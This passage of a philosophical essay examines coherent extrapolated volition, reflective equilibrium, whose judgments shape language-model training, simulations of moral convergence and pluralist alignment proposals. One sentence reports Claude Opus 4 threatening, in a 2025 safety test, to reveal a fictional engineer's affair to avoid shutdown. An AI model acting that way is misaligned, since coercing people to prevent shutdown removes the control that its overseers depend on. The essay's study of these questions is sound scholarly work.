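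Yudkowsky says that programmers, himself included, deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also opposes giving extra weight to wise and kind people, because someone would first have to decide who they are. Rawls made such a selection in 1951 with his panel of competent judges. Yudkowsky would rather extrapolate everyone towards wisdom, since even the best people alive may not be good enough. Bostrom is more willing to accept unequal weights. He discusses "incentive wrapping", in which the AI's goal includes rewards for people who helped the project succeed, possibly in the form of extra weight for their wishes, though he acknowledges that this would compromise the original aim.

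Even without extra votes, programmers have some influence over whose reflection counts. Yudkowsky forbids them to adjust a running CEV but allows them to shut it down before it becomes irrevocable. If the first attempt fails, they may try a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow about three attempts, which still gives programmers some choice over the result. His alternative starting points also replace actual humanity with people who do not exist.

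He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who could only approve or stop the predicted outcome. This would bring one person's considered judgment back as a check on the AI. But even a good judge might be horrified by a good future. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000, and guesses that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A single veto also protects people unequally, because a judge who cares little about digital minds might approve a future that is terrible for them. The Last Judge is worth having as a safeguard against obvious disasters, such as a world in which everyone is in constant pain, but on questions that divide decent people today, the outcome would depend heavily on who the judge was.

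### Asking the public

Philosophers have also tried to bring more people into reflective equilibrium. In 2021 Julian Savulescu and colleagues proposed using surveys of public attitudes as an input to policy. On their approach, even a popular attitude has to fit with ethical principles. For their theory of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them.

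Surveys can reach far more people than interviews, but an interview lets someone say that the researcher has asked the wrong question. Both methods improve on a philosopher consulting only her own judgments, particularly about lives she has not lived. However, the researchers still do most of the work of adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other. A respondent whose judgment conflicts with a principle may never hear about the conflict, so she can't revise her judgment or defend it.

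### Who does the reflecting when companies train language models

The same gap between supplying judgments and revising them appears in current AI systems. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that the companies behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots, have unintentionally arrived at something like wide reflective equilibrium.

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. Brophy compares the moral content of this text to a person's unfiltered first reactions. The company then trains the model on examples of good answers and asks people to rank its outputs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the company trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Brophy treats the examples and rankings as considered judgments.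 He compares the model's resulting behaviour to moral principles, and the company's written rules to background theories. Repeated rounds of feedback correspond to the mutual adjustment of judgments, principles and theories. Testers also try to provoke bad behaviour, much as policies P and Q were used to test the principle "favour the worst off".

| Part of training | Brophy's counterpart | Who supplies it |
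|---|---|---|
| Original text | Initial judgments | People whose writing the company collects |
| Examples and rankings | Considered judgments | Writers and raters the company selects |
| The model's behaviour | Principles | Nobody directly; it results from training |
| Written rules and reward criteria | Background theories | Company authors, sometimes with public input |
| Adversarial tests | New cases | Testers |

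The comparison is weakest at considered judgments. Rawls filters judgments by the conditions under which people make them. A company can select careful raters and discard poor work, but a ranking shows only which answer a rater preferred, not whether that preference was a settled conviction or a guess. Raters also don't usually see which principle their ranking supported or get to reconsider it.

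Another problem is that Brophy lists early drafts of the written rules among the considered judgments, and the rules themselves among both the principles and the background theories. Wide reflective equilibrium is supposed to use each of these to check the others, and Daniels required background theories to have independent support. If the same company document fills all three roles, agreement among them shows very little. Brophy himself warns that such a document is an instruction to the model, with no independent evidence behind it.

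Brophy also recognises that the designers do the real reflecting. His main example is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Brophy objects that the correction runs only one way, from the principles to the answers. He proposes that persistent conflicts should also trigger a review of the principles, overseen by humans. This would bring the process closer to Rawls's, though it matters who conducts the review. When Claude Opus 4 threatened in a 2025 safety test to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, almost anyone could have said that the behaviour needed to change. But where reasonable people disagree about whether the answer or the principle is at fault, company staff would decide.

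Brophy recommends reducing this dependence on developers by collecting feedback from several communities and experimenting with more than one constitution. He also cites Anthropic's use of Polis, an online tool for gathering opinions, to let the public contribute principles. Helping to write the rules does not by itself let the public help revise them after seeing how a model applies them.

### When one answer hides a disagreement

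Including more people does not help much if training then merges their views. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that a single moderate answer from a language model can hide several groups with incompatible values. He presents this as a danger to investigate, not as a measured result.

The choice between policies R and S shows how this could happen. Suppose half the raters count the worst-off person's income three times and therefore prefer R, while the other half count it a hundred times and prefer S. R wins half the comparisons. A standard reward model will learn to score the two policies about equally, just as it would if every rater were undecided and tossed a coin. The language model might then describe the choice as finely balanced, although no rater thinks so. CEV does distinguish these cases in theory, because it treats unpredictable wishes as spread and a clear split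 as a lack of coherence.

Neuman considers whether a language model could approach impartiality by representing many social identities at once, rather than hiding them as Rawls's veil does. He cautions that wealthy and well-connected people produce and preserve more text than others, and that outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups. He cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models' answers matched the opinions of some demographic groups better than others. He adds that an even-handed answer could also come from training that rewards cautious, inclusive language.

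To tell these explanations apart, he suggests comparing a model before and after the company's fine-tuning to see at which stage a moral tendency appears. He also suggests replacing familiar groups with invented ones, such as "Orins" and "Belans", while keeping everyone's income and opportunities the same. If the model's verdict changes when the familiar names return, it is responding to the names as well as to who is worse off. These tests could help identify whose judgments a model reflects, but they could not establish whose it ought to reflect.

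A company that found an imbalance could give some voices more weight, but Neuman points out that it would have to decide whether to weight them by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion. It would also have to decide how much influence to give hateful views. This is Bostrom's problem of the extrapolation base again, except that companies already make these decisions whenever they select text and raters.

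Neuman argues that a government that owes a community a consultation cannot meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say, because people have political standing as well as opinions. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would leave them without a chance to object. The same limit applies to CEV. Prediction may be the only way to include the views of the dead and the unborn, but living adults can speak for themselves, so an AI that only predicts their answers needs a further justification for not asking them.

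## Whether reflection would bring people to the same values

Even once it is settled whose reflection counts, that reflection might not lead to a single answer about what an AI should do. One person might reach different equilibria depending on how her reflection went. Or each person might have only one equilibrium, but it might differ from other people's. In CEV, the first problem is called spread, and firm disagreement between people is a lack of coherence.

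### One person, several equilibria

Rawls conceded in *A Theory of Justice* that the principles a person reaches may depend on both her starting judgments and the course of her reflection, but he set the matter aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

Some evidence suggests that the course of reflection matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. CEV is about people who know more and think better than the philosophers tested, so they would know about order effects and could try to correct for them. But a person who learns that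 she prefers policy R to policy S only because she considered R first still doesn't know which is better, and she needs another reason to decide.

An AI could at least detect when a person's preference depends on which policy she considers first. Yudkowsky wants it to predict her preference for both orders and measure how much the results differ. If she prefers policy R either way, the AI can count that as her wish. If her preference changes with the order, the AI should leave the choice open.

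Making people better by their own standards could widen or narrow the range of things they might want. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. But if she is undecided about what kind of person to become, that decision could affect millions of later ones.

CEV as a whole may also have more than one endpoint, because it can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky recognises that different reasonable starting versions might lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as the result is a good place to live. He points out that small accidents, such as a bird singing outside the programmers' window, will influence the future anyway. That is a fair answer if all the endpoints are good, but a final version that is best by its own standard could still be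 bad, so the programmers would need some other way to tell.

### Different people, different equilibria

Critics of Rawls's method argue that if two careful people reach conflicting equilibria, the method justifies both views, which makes justification merely relative to the person. Scanlon replies that careful reflection does not guarantee justification. He thinks that when someone else's equilibrium conflicts with ours, we should find out where we diverged. We may have started from different judgments, considered different principles or made different revisions, and we may decide that one of us chose badly. If we find no fault on either side, we can conclude that both views are equally justified. Scanlon calls this pluralism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this conclusion is as objective as the conclusion that one side is right.

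This answer is good for a philosopher, who can keep her own view while respecting the other one, but it is less useful to an AI that has to carry out a policy. Suppose two people disagree about R and S because they give different weights to the worst-off person's income. If the AI finds that both weights are equally justified, it knows that neither person is mistaken, but it still has to choose between R and S.

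In his later work, Rawls hoped for a more limited agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. He no longer expected citizens to share a whole moral outlook. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian might each find, for their own reasons, that the same liberal political principles fit their considered judgments.

Coherence in CEV is more like an overlapping consensus than a shared equilibrium, because people can want the same thing for different reasons. The two people who disagree about R and S agree about the four earlier policies. So an AI could often act without everyone accepting the same moral theory. However, Rawls was looking for principles that would let people with different religions and philosophies live under the same institutions. From agreement on those principles, an AI might learn that it should protect freedom of worship, but it would not learn how many people there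 should be in a thousand years, or whether they should still be human.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting agreement

Yudkowsky's main reason for optimism is that many disagreements depend on things that CEV would change. Some people disagree because they have guessed differently about facts or reasoned badly. Others act on impulses that would matter less to them if they were more like the people they wish they were, or that they would not want the AI to count at all. He does not rely on a moral proof that would convince everyone, though the extrapolation would take one into account if it existed.

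Yudkowsky also thinks that goodwill adds up across people but hatred does not. In Belfast, Catholics who hate Protestants and Protestants who hate Catholics want opposite things, so their wishes cancel. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, which he compares to the photons in a laser.

The argument about mistakes is stronger. If two people support different policies only because they disagree about what the policies will do, learning the facts should bring them together. The argument about love and hatred depends too much on the example. Two groups that hate each other may also both hate a third, and then their hatreds add up. Goodwill can conflict too, as when parents want the same scarce medicine for different children. Even people who care equally about everyone may disagree about what to do, as in the R and S example, where both people wish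 all ten recipients well and have the facts right.

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might not want anything coherent. He says that an AI must not force people's wishes to agree, and that if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely". But he would let the AI try a few reasonable definitions of "want" before giving up. For example, it could extrapolate people further into the future, or apply the improvements in a different order. He also suggests that a Last Judge check the answer.

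These limits help, but the search could still make agreement look more solid than it is. Suppose that applying the improvements in one order leads nearly everyone to prefer R, while the other order leaves people evenly split. An AI that tries orders until one produces agreement will choose R and report that humanity wants it. Spread is supposed to measure this dependence on order. Acting only on wishes that survive every reasonable version of the procedure would be safer, but there would be fewer such wishes.

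### What simulations show

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but philosophers have simulated simple versions of it. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) uses a computer model that Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published in 2021. Its illustration begins with someone who accepts three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five. She then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle fits her judgments about the judge and the push but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

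The model scores each combination of judgments and principles. It gives 55% of the weight to how well the principles account for the judgments, 35% to systematicity (having a few principles that imply a lot), and 10% to staying close to the starting judgments. With these weights, the simulated reasoner accepts the principle and gives up her judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley.

For the experiment, Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of seven sentences that had no content and were linked by random arguments. He tried two random starting positions in each set. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 reached what he calls a full equilibrium, in which the score is as high as possible and the principles imply exactly the judgments that the reasoner accepts. He calls two positions compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction.

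| What Freivogel measured | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with only one full equilibrium, among those that reached any | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs that reached the same equilibrium, where each start had only one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |
| Compatible pairs before reflection | 517 of 7,368 | 7% |
| Compatible pairs after reflection | 2,260 of 7,368 | 31% |

Reflection made the simulated reasoners more compatible overall, but most pairs still conflicted afterwards, and 17% of the pairs that began without a conflict ended with one. Freivogel leaves out the starting points that never reached a full equilibrium because he wants to judge the method by its best results. That is reasonable for his purpose, but an AI acting for everyone could not leave out the people whose reflection never settled.

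In a second experiment, Freivogel tried every possible starting position in 30 sets of sentences. Each set had 2,186 positions, of which typically about 870 reached a full equilibrium. These led to only about 22 different endpoints, so reflection cannot justify every position. But for every sentence in every set, at least one endpoint included it and another included its negation, so reflection can eliminate most positions without settling any particular question. Real people probably start much closer together than these starting positions, since they share a biology and much of their culture.

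Freivogel thinks systematicity causes the increase in agreement. When he raised its weight to 55% and lowered the weight for fit to 35%, 57% of pairs were compatible after reflection, although the share compatible before reflection was also higher, at 18%. CEV does not require people's wishes to follow from principles, so people who don't care whether their values are systematic would lack what may be the main cause of agreement in the model.

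*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports more pessimistic results from a different model, which simulates ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case has five yes-or-no features. Each person's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a new case conflicts with her rule, she can change the typical case or the limit, ignore the intuition, or postpone the decision.

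All ten people are certain to reach an equilibrium, but on average they reach nearly ten different ones. They come close to agreeing only when they share a great deal, including the starting rule, the order of the cases, the ranking of the features and the usual way of handling conflicts. Giving people more intuitions makes them agree less, because each intuition is another possible reason to change the rule.

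Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find agreement even harder. But one simplification seems to make agreement harder in the model, where nobody reconsiders a case after accepting or rejecting it. This guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it also locks in the effects of whichever cases she met first. In a wide reflective equilibrium every judgment stays open to revision, so two people who discovered that they had diverged by accident could revise their earlier judgments.

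Both models show that careful reasoning alone does not ensure agreement, but they cannot be used to estimate how often people would agree, since they contain no actual moral beliefs. They also leave out conversation, which CEV includes in the phrase "had grown up farther together". Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that interaction explains much of the agreement in real communities, while Freivogel leaves open whether it would produce consensus or polarisation. If people would agree only after talking to each other, the result might depend on who spoke to whom and who was more persuasive.

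### Acting only where people agree

Another objection to CEV is that the world's moral codes are too different to blend into one. Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that the AI does not need to blend them, because it should act only where people's wishes would agree after reflection.

This answers the objection, but staying out favors whichever policy is already in force. Suppose half of humanity would prefer R after reflection, half would prefer S, and R is in force. If the AI does nothing, R continues, but S would have continued if it had come first, so reflection doesn't affect the outcome. Those left outside the extrapolation base may fare even worse, as with the blocking vote that leaves animals unprotected.

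The same problem arises if the project stops. Yudkowsky says that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, the programmers can say no, and humanity "will be no worse off than before". But he also expects careless AI projects to destroy the world if nobody prevents it. If he is right, stopping leaves everyone exposed to the next project. He recognises this, saying it might be better to try another starting point, despite accusations of rigging the result, than to give up and let humanity perish.

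Inaction can still be fair. If people can settle the choice between R and S in an election, an AI that stays out leaves the decision to them, which seems better than deciding by lot on their behalf. But this depends on whether people have a fair way to decide, because if a dictator has imposed R, staying out helps the dictator.

### Planning for disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on the same values. They associate this assumption with CEV and place reflective equilibrium in the same tradition of trying to correct people's flawed judgments.

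Critics argue that many disagreements have outlasted improvements in education and information, and that people also disagree about what counts as good evidence. One community may trust experiments and another a sacred text. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's hope that knowing more would bring people together, because someone has to decide what counts as knowing more. However, the fact that people still disagree is only weak evidence about ideal reflection, which nobody has tried. The criticism is also partly unfair, because Yudkowsky allows that people's wishes may not cohere, and Rawls never claimed that everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

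Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which laws, customs and institutions hold different communities together. For example, drivers with different destinations and religions can all obey the same traffic laws. The researchers propose that AI systems should adapt to their context, that communities should help set the norms for the systems they use, that these norms should keep changing in response to feedback, and that many overlapping authorities should share control.

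This is a weaker requirement than Rawls's overlapping consensus. Rawls wanted citizens to accept shared principles for moral reasons of their own, whereas Leibo and colleagues think a society can be stable when people obey rules out of self-interest, habit or fear of punishment. Their view is realistic, but a stable arrangement may be unjust. Local control also doesn't settle disputes between communities. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. An AI that serves both the baker and the couple has to work out whose norms apply, and the two communities may disagree about that as well.

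Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose instead that every AI should meet minimum standards whatever its users prefer. It should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these standards, it could adapt to different cultures and values. They argue that the standards help people achieve almost any goal, and compare them to Rawls's primary goods, things such as liberties and income that people want whatever their other goals are.

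Kazeev and Phan object to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) mainly because it makes everything depend on what people would want. If idealised people would approve of a benevolent lie, an AI following CEV would tell it, but an AI that met Kazeev and Phan's standards would not. They also point out that predicting what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" already requires accuracy and competence, which we can test an AI for today.

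Critics might say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each of its four standards can be tested without relying on public opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the AI itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. This works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, because a government can apply an unjust law predictably. They also expect the floor to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but it is hard to see which standard would do so where segregation is legal and the AI describes it truthfully. Ruling out that endorsement seems to require a moral judgment about equality.

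The floor also leaves the choice between R and S open, since an AI could recommend either one competently, honestly and lawfully. Kazeev and Phan suggest that an AI should present the range of reasonable views on such questions. That is good advice for an AI that answers questions, but if an AI distributed the income, someone would still have to choose a policy.
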